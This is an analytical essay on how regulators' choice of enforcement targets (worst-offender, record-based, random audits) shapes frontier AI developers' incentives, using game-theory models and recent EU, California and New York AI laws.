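# How enforcement targeting shapes AI developers' incentives to be merely not the worst

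## The question, the ways to choose a target, and who can penalise AI developers

Enforcement targeting is how a regulator with too few staff to follow up every violation decides whom to inspect, investigate or penalise. Tax offices, environmental inspectorates and financial supervisors all do it. Regulators of artificial intelligence have only just begun. California's law on the most capable AI models took effect in January 2026, the European Union gained the power to fine model makers that August, and New York's law follows in January 2027. Developers will watch how each regulator chooses its cases.

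An example shows why the choice might matter. Suppose four frontier developers (companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models) compete for the same customers, and that someone can score the safety of each from 0 to 100. The law requires a score of at least 70. Developer A scores 80, B 60, C 55 and D 30. B, C and D are all breaking the law, but the regulator has the staff for only one case a year, and it pursues the worst offender, D. B has little reason to climb to 70, because it can escape a penalty by staying above D, even if it drops to 35. The same is true of C, and of A, which is paying for more safety than it needs to avoid a penalty.

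Competition pushes developers the same way. The New York legislator Alex Bores, in *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, describes a Company A that spends six months on safety testing and a Company B that spends three and launches first. Company A loses market share and cuts its testing to three months in the next cycle, then to two, then to one. Bores's remedy is a legal minimum that an attorney general can sue to enforce. The four-developer case is about what can go wrong after a legislature adopts that remedy. If enforcement only ever reaches the worst firm, then in practice that firm's conduct sets the minimum for the others.

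### Five ways to choose a target

Taking the worst offender is one option among several. Here are five, applied to the same four developers:

- Under a **fixed-standard rule**, the regulator penalises any firm that falls below a stated level, whatever other firms do. With the level at 70, B, C and D all pay.
- Under a **rank rule**, the regulator penalises or inspects the lowest-ranked firm or firms, whatever their absolute level. D pays at 30, and would still pay at 75 if the other three stood at 90.
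- Under a **record rule**, the regulator inspects a firm more often and fines it more heavily after finding it in violation. D broke the rules last year, so inspectors now visit every quarter instead of every year, and a second fine is three times the first.
- With a **priority list**, the regulator announces in advance the order in which it will act against firms that do not comply. It might say in January that it will pursue A if A is below 70, B if A complies, then C, then D.
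- With a **random audit**, every firm has the same chance of inspection. The regulator draws one of the four names from a hat.

The competitive audit is a softer version of the rank rule, in which a firm's chance of inspection rises as it looks worse than its peers in the same period. D might face a chance of one in two and A one in twenty. The chance still depends on comparison with rivals, but every firm has some chance of being inspected.

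In practice these rules have to be combined, because a fixed standard determines which firms have broken the law but not which firm to pursue first when three have broken it and the staff can handle one. In the example, the legislature wrote a fixed-standard rule, and the regulator turned it into a rank rule by always starting with D. If the regulator had picked one of the violators at random, under the same statute and with the same staff, B would have faced a one-in-three chance of a penalty instead of none.

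### How a race to the middle would show up

A race to the middle occurs when firms that could be safer settle just above the level at which enforcement begins. Unlike Bores's race to the bottom, it has a floor. Under a fixed-standard rule, the floor is the standard, so the harm from settling depends on how high the legislature set it. Under a rank rule, the floor is the worst firm's conduct, which nobody chose as a standard and which can get worse.

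Three signs in the data would give it away.

Suppose inspectors scored several thousand factories against a standard of 70 and found many at 71 and 72, but few at 69 or 85. The obvious reading of this *bunching just above a cut-off* is that managers were aiming just to pass. Under a rank rule, the cut-off moves with other firms' scores, so bunching would appear as a small gap between the worst firm and the rest. There are too few frontier developers to draw a useful histogram, so evidence of bunching has to come mostly from industries with many more firms.

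To blame targeting for safer firms drifting down towards the worst, one would want to see the drift begin or speed up once the regulator adopts the rule, or to find it stronger where the rule applies than where it does not. A narrowing gap between the firms is not enough, because the gap also narrows when the worst firm improves, which the regulator wants. A decline among the safer firms is not enough either, because Bores's Company A would cut its testing even in a country with no regulator.

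When a regulator penalises the worst firm, middling firms may not react. A change in other firms' conduct after a penalty on one firm is called spillover deterrence. If D pays a fine and B and C stay at 60 and 55, they have apparently concluded that the fine had nothing to do with them. No reaction from A would prove little, since A already complies. D may be a laggard, a firm that stays the least safe whatever the penalty and so draws the enforcement every year, in which case B and C can carry on unchanged indefinitely. If D reforms or leaves the market, C becomes the least safe firm and should start to improve.

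### Why the regulator has to choose

The European Commission's AI Office is the clearest example of the staff shortage. It has sole authority to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). Five days before the office's powers to penalise took effect, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 people. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, had earlier given a slightly higher figure, telling a member of the European Parliament that the office employed more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, as Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

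The EU AI Office is adding 38 people, according to McNeil (2026) in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*. Politis, in *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, counted 71 people in the office's compliance and safety units together and expected about 40 more posts during 2027. These are probably the same recruits, and they would bring the two units to roughly 110 people. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, a figure that Lawfare cites in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Besides the models themselves, Politis notes, the office oversees AI systems that model providers build on their own models, and AI inside very large online platforms and search engines.

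One might object that 36 people should be able to monitor ten companies, since only OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a short list of others train frontier models.

Regulators can probably monitor AI developers. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within weeks of gaining its powers, as Mätzler describes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Building a case that ends in a fine is much more work. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure. To evaluate a model, the Commission must specify what access it needs, which can include the model's weights (the trained numbers that determine its behaviour) and the infrastructure that hosts it. If it appoints outside experts, it must check that they are independent of the developer. Before imposing a fine, it must send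 preliminary findings, allow at least 21 days for a reply and, on request, give the developer's lawyers access to its file. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A company with billions in revenue can contest every step, and it may well have released a newer model before the case closes.

So the regulator can watch every developer and penalise few. But having so few firms also makes it easier for each to judge where it ranks. The manager of one factory among thousands has only a vague idea of where the factory ranks, while a frontier developer can read its rivals' published safety policies and test results and make a decent guess at who is last. Serious incidents are harder to compare, because California and New York both keep developers' incident reports out of public records. Still, if a regulator applied a rank rule to this industry, the firms would be unusually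 well placed to exploit it.

### Who can penalise a developer, and by how much

The European Union can impose the largest fines. The European Commission's *Article 101*, the AI Act's provision on model makers, lets the Commission fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit once turnover exceeds €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The infringement must be intentional or negligent, and withholding requested information or access to a model is a separate infringement. These powers have applied since 2 August 2026, but full enforcement for models already on the EU market before August 2025 starts in August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. The Commission can also require a developer to reduce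 a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. For a company that earns its revenue by selling access to its models, losing the European market could cost more than the fine.

As written, this is a fixed-standard rule, because Article 101 ties the size of the fine to the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, with no comparison to rivals. But the Commission can choose whom to pursue. Article 5 of the implementing regulation provides that it "may" open proceedings, and sets no order among violators. The article also allows emergency measures before proceedings begin, including keeping a model off the market, where there is an urgent risk of serious damage. That is sensible, but it draws attention towards the most dangerous case. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission starts with technical discussions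 about compliance and keeps its formal powers for cases where those discussions are not enough. A developer could read this as a warning that any unresolved violation will lead to a penalty, or as a hint that moderately cooperative firms will be left alone.

California's penalties are far smaller. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The penalty applies to "large frontier developers", which have trained or begun training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. One million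 dollars is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company in that group and 0.005% for a company with $20 billion in revenue. A frontier developer below the revenue threshold has some duties under the act but does not face this penalty, so the attorney general might be unable to fine the least safe developer in the industry under SB 53.

A large developer is liable under SB 53 if it fails to publish or submit a required document, makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, fails to report a critical safety incident, or breaks its own safety framework. The framework is an unusual fixed standard because each developer writes its own. It must cover ten topics, including how the developer incorporates "industry-consensus best practices", but the statute does not set a minimum level of safety for models. A developer may weaken its framework if it publishes the new version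 and a justification within 30 days. Several developers could therefore lower their commitments together and all still comply.

California may close some of this gap. Kuang (2026) reported in September that the governor had ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (*Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). In November, his office announced next steps on mandatory standards and oversight (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). New state laws also set standards for independent audits of AI (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*).

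New York's RAISE Act copies much of SB 53, including the size threshold and the penalty for developers that break their own frameworks. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final amendments on 27 March 2026, but the act does not take effect until 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), lets the attorney general seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The original limits were $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The amendments kept the threefold increase for repeat offenders, which is half of a record rule, but the text does not provide for the other half, closer inspection after a violation.

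The act also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services, which can make rules and charge a developer $1,000 a day for failing to file a required disclosure statement. Large frontier developers each pay a proportionate share of the scheme's running costs. If the department makes full use of its power to collect these payments, New York may have less need than Brussels to limit how many cases it pursues.

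General consumer law applies alongside these statutes. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general can sue companies, including AI developers, for unfair or deceptive practices, and both SB 53 and the RAISE Act leave existing legal duties and remedies in place. There is no single maximum penalty. Civil penalties under state consumer laws usually accumulate by violation, so the total can grow with the number of customers affected. Bores cites a related example, New York's data-security law, under which the attorney general has won lawsuits and settlements against companies that failed to protect personal data. A deception claim depends on a gap between what a company told its customers and what it did, so, like the penalty for breaking one's own framework, it most affects developers that promise a lot.

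The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 adds no penalties to this list because its commitments are voluntary, as the law firm Arnold & Porter notes in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Members of Congress have made three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, but none is law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

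## What theory predicts when only the worst firm is penalised

In *The Hired Gun Mechanism*, Andreoni and Gee (2011) argue that penalising only the worst offender should bring everyone into full compliance at low cost, even though such a policy seems to invite every other firm to slip towards the worst one. They note that police tend to ticket the fastest car on the road, so a driver "only needs to be the second fastest car". But if every driver tries to be second fastest, nobody can settle at a speed above the limit, because whoever is fastest has a reason to slow down.

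Both predictions can be right, under different conditions. A smaller version of the four-developer case lets us change those conditions one at a time.

### How penalising one firm can move all four

Four developers each choose a whole-number safety level from 0 to 10 without seeing the others' choices. Each unit of safety costs 1, so full compliance with the law, at level 10, costs 10. The regulator then fines the lowest developer 12. If several tie for lowest, each is fined 12. Nobody is fined if all four choose 10.

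A developer that chooses level 0 will certainly pay the fine, because nobody can be lower, and its total cost will be 12. Level 10 costs 10 and never attracts a fine, so it is cheaper than level 0 whatever the other three developers do. All four developers can work this out, so nobody chooses 0. Level 1 is then the lowest level anyone might choose, and a developer there will certainly pay the fine, for a total of 13, which rules out level 1 as well. The same reasoning rules out levels 2 to 9 in turn. Only level 10 is left, so everyone complies fully and the regulator never collects a fine.

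Game theorists call this the iterated elimination of dominated strategies, and Andreoni and Gee argue for their own rule in the same way. They compare it to a guessing game in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the others' average wins. The reasoning lowers every guess to 0 in that game and raises safety to 10 here.

Reasoning ten steps ahead is hard for a company, and each company also has to trust the other three to do it. Suppose instead that every developer looks only at last year's levels and moves to the lowest one that would have escaped the fine, which is one unit above its lowest rival. A starts at 8, B at 6, C at 5 and D at 3. In the first year A, B and C all drop to 4, because D was at 3, while D rises to 6, because C was at 5. All four are at 5 in the second year, then climb one unit a year and reach 10 in year seven. The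 rule eventually works, but A, the safest developer, halves its safety level in the first year and doesn't get back to 8 until year five. Anyone who checked after one year would conclude that the rule was pulling developers toward the middle.

The exemption at 10 also matters, because without it four developers at 10 would each pay 10 for safety and another 12 in fines. Any of them could save 10 by spending nothing on safety and paying only the fine. A rank rule can lead firms to full compliance and keep them there only if fully compliant firms are exempt from the fine whatever their rank, so the rule needs a fixed standard for full compliance.

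### A fine that is too small, and ties that are too cheap

If the fine is cut to 6, a developer that does nothing pays at most 6, so no developer will spend more than 6 on safety. They do not settle at 6 either, because all four would tie and each pay the fine on top of the 6 they spent. One of them would do better to drop to 0 and pay only the fine. The other three then need only level 1. The developer at 0 can then avoid the fine by moving to 2, and the competition starts again.

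If developers can choose any level, not just whole numbers, and each randomises its choice so that rivals can't predict it, the average safety level is 4.5. A developer at 0 is certain to be fined 6. Every other level in use must also have an expected cost of 6, including any fine, or developers would stop using the more expensive ones. The four developers therefore expect to pay 24 in total. The single fine accounts for 6 of that, which leaves 18 for safety, or 4.5 each.

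When the fine is weak, rivalry to avoid being the worst produces more safety than an ambitious fixed standard does. If every developer below a fixed standard of 10 faced the same fine of 6, all four would do nothing and pay the fine, because complying would cost 10. A legislature could do slightly better than rivalry by lowering the standard to 5, which every developer would then meet. But full safety requires a fine larger than the whole cost of complying, and California's maximum of $1 million per violation is probably too small for a company with billions in revenue.

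Suppose the fine is 12 again, but the regulator has staff for only one case and draws lots when several developers tie for lowest. Full safety is still an equilibrium, so no developer gains by changing its own level alone. If the other three are at 10, a developer at 9 is alone in last place and pays 9 + 12 = 21. But the step-by-step argument fails at its first step, because level 0 is no longer a mistake in every case. When all four are at 0, each faces a one-in-four chance of the fine, an expected cost of 3, which is far less than the 10 that full safety costs.

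With steps that cost 1, this hardly matters, because a developer in a four-way tie can escape an expected fine of 3 by spending 1. But safety measures often can't be taken in small steps. A company either builds a secure facility for its model weights or it doesn't. Suppose only levels 0, 5 and 10 are available. A developer tied with the other three at 5 expects to pay 5 + 3 = 8. Moving up would cost 10 and dropping to 0 would bring a fine of 12, so it stays where it is. The others face the same choice, so all four can stay at 5 indefinitely while the regulator fines one of them each year. They could get stuck at 0 in the same way.

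This race to the middle happens even without a stubborn firm. If the regulator could fine everyone in the tie, each developer at 5 would face a total of 17 and would move up to 10. Announcing a tie-breaking order in advance would also move them to 10, with only one case a year, because A would know that no one else in the tie could be fined instead.

### The hired-gun penalty

Andreoni and Gee's own penalty is more delicate than a flat fine of 12. They imagine a group that appoints an enforcer, the "hired gun", and they ask how small the penalty can be. It need only make the lowest contributor wish it had been second lowest. If z is the lowest level and y the next lowest, the lowest pays

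P = y − z + 1

and if everyone ties below full compliance, each pays 1. Suppose D is at 2 and the next developer is at 5. D pays a penalty of 5 − 2 + 1 = 4, on top of the 2 it spent on safety. That makes 6, and its rival spent 5, so D would rather have been in its rival's place.

The enforcer has to know only two levels exactly, and the penalty is tiny when the two worst firms are close together. This makes the rule attractive for a regulator with few staff. But the threatened penalty has to be large for a firm far behind the others. For example, a developer at 0 would owe 11 if the others were at 10.

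The formula comes from Andreoni and Gee's public good game, in which each unit a player contributes returns an amount α to every member of the group, including the contributor. For AI developers, α might stand for the benefit of having fewer accidents of their own and more public trust in the industry. A developer that adds a unit of safety gives up 1 and gets back α, so its payoff falls by 1 − α.

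Liu, Riyanto and Zhang (2019), in *Firing the Right Bullets*, noticed that the formula bundles together two penalties that do different jobs. They separate them:

- A firm that is lowest while others are higher pays y − z + u. The extra charge u discourages firms from being at the bottom alone.
- If all firms tie below full compliance, each pays a tie penalty t, which discourages them from settling there together.

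Andreoni and Gee set both u and t to 1. Liu and colleagues show that full compliance is the only equilibrium if t is greater than 1 − α and u is greater than 1 − 2α. If a firm tied for last moves up one unit, it spends a net 1 − α and escapes the penalty t, so it gains only if t is greater than 1 − α. If it moves down one unit, it saves 1 − α and also escapes t, but it is now alone at the bottom by one unit and pays 1 + u. Moving up is therefore better than moving down if u is greater than 1 − 2α.

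With α at 2/3, the value in both sets of experiments, a tie penalty just above 1/3 is enough in theory, and u can be almost nothing. With α at 0.1, t must exceed 0.9 and u must exceed 0.8. So the less a developer gains from its own safety work, the heavier both penalties have to be. (In the laboratory, groups under Andreoni and Gee's version mostly climbed close to full contribution.)

If the tie penalty is too small, firms can get stuck at any level they share. They got stuck at level 5 because drawing lots had cut the expected penalty for a tie from 12 to 3, while the next step up cost 5. The outcome can be worse if u is also too small. An earlier version of the paper, *How Large Should the "Bullets" be?* (Liu, Riyanto and Zhang, 2017), describes a range of values in which firms undercut one another to zero. For instance, with α at 0.3, t at 0.6 and u at 0.2, a firm in a tie gains 0.1 by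 moving down a unit and loses 0.1 by moving up one.

The tie penalty is hard for an understaffed regulator to enforce. If four firms have settled at the same mediocre level, the regulator has to bring four cases instead of one, and none of the firms looks outrageous.

### One developer that will not move

All of this assumes that every developer would rather comply than keep paying fines. If the fine is again a flat 12 but D stays at 2 whatever happens, A, B and C each choose 3. At that level, each spends 3 and pays no fine. At 2 or below they would also owe 12, and anything they spent above 3 would be wasted. The elimination argument fails at level 3 because a developer there is no longer certain to be the lowest. D pays its fine every year, and the regulator uses its one case on the only firm that doesn't respond.

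D may accept being fined as the worst firm because safety costs it more than it costs the others. If each unit of safety cost D 7 instead of 1, D would rather stay at level 0 and pay the fine of 12 than spend 14 to reach level 2, and A, B and C could then stop at level 1. D may also be short of money. A company with only 4 in the bank can lose at most 4 to a fine of 12, so it will never spend more than 4 to avoid it.

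Andreoni and Gee saw this effect and counted it as a merit. When one player refuses to comply, the others' best reply is to comply only slightly more, which keeps the penalties small. That is reasonable for a homeowners' association, where one difficult neighbour shouldn't lead to ruinous fines. For a safety regulator it is a serious failure, because three developers that would have gone to 10 are now at 3. The penalty formula also keeps the laggard's penalty small. With D at 2 and the others at 3, D owes only 3 − 2 + 1 = 2 a year.

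The others can also drop lower without being penalised when the lowest firm is lower. If D drops from 2 to 0, A, B and C can drop to 1. If a new company enters the market at 1, everyone else can drop to 2, including D. But a lower firm protects the others only if the regulator would penalise it instead of them. A small developer below California's revenue threshold doesn't protect them as long as the attorney general ranks only the companies that the law allows the state to fine.

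If the regulator forces D up to 10, or D leaves the market, A, B and C become the joint lowest at 3 and each owes 12. The step-by-step argument then starts again from level 3 and ends with everyone at 10. If the regulator has to pick one of the three by lot to fine, each faces an expected fine of 4, which is enough to justify a step costing 1 but not one costing 5. And if C is also a laggard and won't go above 3, A and B will stop at 4.

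Once one firm lags behind the others, the kind of penalty matters more than its size. Raising D's fine from 12 to 120 does not make A, B and C safer unless D responds to it. An order taking D's model off the market would prompt the others to improve, and the European Commission has the power to issue one.

If the regulator had the staff for a second case, it could instead fine the two lowest developers. D would still be last, but A, B and C would now have to avoid second-to-last place too. By the elimination argument, all three would then rise to 10, unless one of them was also a laggard.

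A penalty on the lowest performer can also drive weak firms out by itself. *Carrots and Sticks* (Moldovanu, Sela and Shi, 2008) analyses contests in which players differ in ability and can decline to take part. In its two-player example, abilities are spread evenly and the winner receives a prize of 1. Total effort is highest when the loser's penalty is 0.16. This penalty keeps out the weakest 16% of potential players, much as an entry fee would, and raises total effort by about 8% compared with no penalty.

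### When the regulator cannot measure safety exactly

We have so far assumed that the regulator knows every developer's safety level, but in reality it would have to rely on tests and documents that are partly wrong. Tournament theory deals with this problem. Lazear and Rosen developed it in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (1981) to study firms that pay workers according to their rank instead of their output. A fine on the lowest-ranked developer is a tournament with one negative prize.

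Suppose the regulator observes each developer's true safety plus an error that is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range of width w. Reaching safety level s costs s²/2, so the marginal cost at that level is s, and each further unit of safety costs more than the last. The developer with the lowest measured safety pays a fine F.

When all four developers have the same true level of safety, one that raises its level by a small amount d lowers its chance of coming last by d/w, where w is the width of the range of scores it might receive. The improvement shifts the whole range up by d. This removes a band of scores at the bottom, where the developer was certain to come last, and adds an equally wide band at the top, where it can't come last. The chance of scoring within a band that wide is d/w. *The nature of tournaments* (Akerlof and Holden, 2010) shows that the result holds for any number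 of contestants.

An extra unit of safety therefore saves F/w in expected fines and costs s. Identical developers stop where the two are equal:

s = F/w

With a fine of 12, the four developers each choose a safety level of 3 when the error, w, is 4, but only 1.5 when w is 8. Doubling the error halves safety, and the regulator would have to double the fine to restore it. One developer also pays the fine every year, and because all four are equally safe, the error alone determines which one.

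The formula holds only when the error is fairly large. With w at 1, it gives a safety level of 12, which would cost a developer 72, whereas doing nothing would cost at most 12. Developers then go back to trying to outguess one another.

A fixed standard would not handle error much better. If the regulator fines every developer that scores below a mark that lies within the range of error, one more unit of safety again cuts the chance of a fine by 1/w. This fits Lazear and Rosen's result that paying risk-neutral workers by rank can induce the same effort as paying them by output.

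Errors that affect every firm equally do not change how the firms rank. Suppose evaluators switch to harder tests and every score falls by 5. All four developers might now fail a fixed standard through no fault of their own, but their ranks would stay the same. *A Comparison of Tournaments and Contracts* (Green and Stokey, 1983) shows that ranking is the better scheme when such common shocks are large enough, and that judging each contestant separately is better when there are none. This is a strong argument for comparing firms with one another in an industry where tests change as often as the products do.

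The formula also assumes that the developers are alike. Suppose w is 4, three developers are at 3 and A is at 10. A could fall to 7 without risking the lowest score, because its unluckiest result would still be level with its rivals' luckiest. The penalty therefore gives A no reason to be safer than 7. Akerlof and Holden make the same point about strong performers in general, who are so rarely near the bottom that a penalty there hardly affects them.

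Error does have one good effect. Fix D at 0 as a laggard, and let A, B and C choose freely. Each of them now comes last only if D happens to score higher as well. For a developer at the very bottom of its own range, the chance of that is 1 − s/w, so its choice becomes

s = (F/w)(1 − s/w)

With a fine of 12, this gives 0.9 when w is 1, 1.5 when w is 2, 1.7 when w is 4 and 1.3 when w is 8. With perfect measurement, the three would stay barely above 0. Moderate doubt about who will come last keeps them from settling just above the laggard, and a competitive audit is designed to create that doubt.

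### Punishing the worst or rewarding the best

A regulator could instead reward the safest developer, perhaps with government contracts or quicker approvals. Economists have compared the two approaches at length, and penalising the worst does surprisingly well.

Akerlof and Holden find that the best scheme often penalises the worst performers more than it rewards the best. An extra dollar means less to people the richer they are, so it takes a bigger reward than penalty to get the same effort. When there are only two levels of pay, penalising only the worst performer is often the best choice. In their numerical examples, this comes close to the best possible scheme, while rewarding only the top performer does markedly worse. The advantage can disappear if contestants can't afford large penalties, or if they differ a lot in how productive their effort is.

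The best reward scheme also depends on the cost of extra effort. *Choosing your own luck* summarises Fang, Noe and Strack's result that when each extra unit of effort costs more than the last, rewarding everyone equally except the worst performer produces the most effort. When each extra unit costs less, a single prize for the winner is better. Safety work could plausibly fit either case. Companies make the easy fixes first, so later ones cost more, but a good testing team gets cheaper to use once a company has built it.

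In Moldovanu and colleagues' model, whether it is better to penalise the lowest contestant or reward the highest depends on how many contestants are strong. If most are, penalising the lowest works better at the same cost, because even a strong contestant worries that its rivals are just as good and that it might come last. If abilities are spread evenly, the two work equally well. With evenly spread abilities and penalties that are fixed in size and cost the organiser nothing, it is best to penalise half the contestants, or two developers out of four.

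Weak contestants give up more easily when the only prize is at the top, because they have little hope of winning it. *The optimal allocation of prizes in tournaments of heterogeneous agents* (Balafoutas, Dutcher and colleagues, 2012) shows that penalising a few at the bottom discourages weak contestants less. The result covers only mild differences in ability.

That restriction matters for AI developers. The case for penalising the worst firm depends on every firm having a real chance of coming last and a real chance of avoiding it. If one developer is known to be far behind, the others have no real chance of coming last, and it has no real chance of avoiding last place. Success in these models also mostly means total effort or the organiser's profit. A regulator worried about catastrophe may care more about the least safe developer than about either total, and would then have more reason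 to focus on the worst firm even if the others make little effort.

### Ranking developers by their accidents

A regulator that doesn't trust its tests might rank developers by their past accidents. This works badly when accidents are rare. Suppose D has a 4% chance of a serious accident each year, and A, B and C have a 2% chance each. In about nine years out of ten there is no accident, so the regulator has nothing to rank. When there are accidents, 60% of them happen to A, B or C, because there are three of them. A regulator that penalises whoever had the accident will therefore usually penalise one of the safer developers. Even after 100 years at these rates, there is only about a 73% chance that D has had more accidents than A.

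The incentive is also weak. If D cuts its risk from 4% to 2%, a fine of 12 per accident costs it 0.24 less a year on average, so it will spend at most 0.24 on the improvement. To justify spending 3, the fine would have to be 150. The company may be unable to pay a fine that large, especially if the accident has already ruined it.

The effect of penalising only the worst firm also depends on how luck is distributed. In *Tournament Rewards and Heavy Tails*, Drugov and Ryvkin (2018) explain that luck decides the ranking in a contest between equals, and that a little extra effort changes a contestant's rank only if the next score is close. They find that singling out the last contestant is the best scheme when luck occasionally produces very large gains, because most scores then bunch near the bottom and a little extra effort is enough to escape last place.

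The penalty motivates less effort when luck takes the form of rare disasters. Most developers have an uneventful year, and the one that comes last has had a setback so large that it would have come last even with somewhat more effort. Suppose four identical developers have the same cost of s²/2 and face a fine of 12, and luck follows an exponential distribution (many small values and a few large ones) with an average of 3 units. They choose a safety level of 3 if the luck comes as windfalls, but only 1 if it comes as setbacks. With setbacks and eight developers, they choose 0.5. To make last place depend on effort, a regulator has to rank developers on things that happen often, such as failed tests, near misses and late incident reports.

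## What theory predicts when past violations decide who is inspected

If the regulator looks only at each developer's own record, having a worse rival doesn't protect a developer from inspection. A developer that fails an inspection is inspected again, however bad its rivals are. Even so, this rule may not stop the race to the middle, because in the standard model of it, firms with clean records break the law.

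Harrington (1988), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, tried to explain why American firms mostly obeyed pollution laws that regulators hardly enforced. *Implementing Environmental Regulation*, a survey of the field by Heyes (2000), reports that Connecticut, one of Harrington's examples, recorded about 800 violations in an average year. The state imposed penalties in only 21 cases, and the average penalty was $221. Harrington proposed that firms fear the attention that follows a violation more than the fine. The extra compliance a regulator gets this way is called enforcement leverage.

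### Two groups and three strategies

The regulator sorts firms into two groups. Inspectors rarely visit the light group, and the fine there is small or zero. They visit the strict group often, and the fine is as large as the law allows. Only an inspection can move a firm from one group to the other:

- If inspectors find a violation in the light group, the firm moves to the strict group.
- If they find compliance in the strict group, the firm moves back to the light group, either always or with some fixed probability.
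- In every other case the firm stays where it is.

In *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, Cason and Gangadharan (2006) explain that a firm can choose to comply always, never, or only when targeted (while it is in the strict group). Harrington proved that complying only in the light group is never the cheapest choice.

Suppose compliance costs 10 per period, and a cost next period counts for 95% of the same cost today. A firm in the light group has a one-in-ten chance of being inspected and pays no fine. In the strict group, the chance is one in two and the fine is 12. A firm in the strict group always returns to the light group if an inspection finds it compliant.

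A firm that never complies ends up in the strict group for good, where it expects to pay 6 a period. For a firm that complies only when targeted, let L be the expected cost of all present and future periods starting from the light group, and S the same cost starting from the strict group:

L = 0.95 × (0.9L + 0.1S)

S = 10 + 0.95 × (0.5L + 0.5S)

Solving these gives the middle row of the table.

| Strategy | Total cost, starting in the light group | Total cost, starting in the strict group |
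|---|---|---|
| Never comply | 78.6 | 120 |
| Comply only when targeted | 30.6 | 46.8 |
| Always comply | 200 | 200 |

The firm's costs are lowest if it complies only when targeted, whichever group it starts in. In the strict group, compliance costs 10 and a violation costs 6 on average, so the firm pays 4 extra to comply. In return, it gets a one-in-two chance of moving to the light group, where its future costs are about 16 lower. After discounting, that chance is worth 7.7, more than the extra 4.

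In the light group the same firm saves 10 by violating. The one-in-ten chance of moving to the strict group costs it only about 1.5, so it violates every time.

On average the firm spends ten periods in the light group and then two in the strict group, before the cycle repeats. It therefore complies one-sixth of the time. It never pays a fine, and inspectors visit it once every six periods on average. If the regulator made the same number of visits at random, with a fine of 12 for any violation, the expected fine would be 2 a period and the firm would never comply. Targeting therefore produces more compliance from the same number of visits, but firms comply only while they are in the strict group. Cason and Gangadharan call it ironic that the "good guys" can cheat while the "bad guys" comply.

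### Why a bigger threat does not help

Friesen (2001), in *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, shows that a firm in the light group complies only if the expected fine there is at least as large as the cost of compliance, so a harsher strict group does not make firms in the light group comply. With a maximum fine of 12, inspectors would have to visit firms in the light group in five periods out of six to make them comply, as often as they would without groups.

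A firm in the strict group can always avoid the fine by complying, at a cost of 10 a period. A firm that always complies in the light group already pays 10 a period, so being moved to the strict group can't make it worse off. Raising the strict group's fine from 12 to 1,200 would therefore not change how firms in the light group behave. Friesen concludes that targeting has no advantage over treating every firm alike if the goal is full compliance.

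Under a record rule, unlike a rank rule, a developer in good standing doesn't have to be safer than any of its competitors, and it can be as unsafe as it likes until it is inspected.

How much this matters depends on what compliance involves. A factory that runs its filters one month in six still pollutes less over the year, but a developer that guards its model weights on the same schedule probably gains very little, because a thief can steal them in any of the other five months.

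A company may also pay for compliance only once. Suppose a secure facility costs 100 to build and nothing to run. A developer in the strict group will build it, because it would otherwise face 120 in expected fines, and will keep complying after it returns to the light group. A developer in the light group will still wait until an inspector catches it. The record rule works better for this kind of safety measure, because inspectors need to catch each developer only once.

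Leverage also depends on firms being able to return to the light group. If a developer's count of violations under New York's RAISE Act never resets, the developer cannot return to that group by behaving well after its first violation. It then only compares the larger fine with the cost of compliance, and the law has no leverage in Harrington's sense.

A regulator could instead make one group permanent. Cason and Gangadharan describe an older model, developed by Greenberg for income tax, with a third group for habitual offenders that nobody can leave. It can cut violations dramatically, because a firm that reoffends in the strict group can never return to the light group. But if inspectors sometimes mistake compliance for a violation, every firm eventually ends up in the third group, and the regulator has to inspect all of them every period. That is a serious weakness for AI regulators, whose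 tests are still unreliable.

### Listing firms at random

Friesen proposes that the regulator instead move firms into the strict group at random. It would still release them only when an inspection shows that they comply, and it would not inspect firms in the light group.

In the example, a violating firm in the light group has a one-in-ten chance of moving to the strict group each period. If the regulator instead picks firms to move at random with the same odds, each firm faces the same prospects and behaves the same way. But the regulator no longer has to inspect the light group, which had taken half of its inspections, and can use those inspections on a larger strict group. If it raises the odds to one in four, firms are in the strict group a third of the time, so compliance doubles with no extra inspections.

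This leaves firms slightly less room to violate. Firms in the light group still violate, now knowing that nobody will check, but they spend less time in that group.

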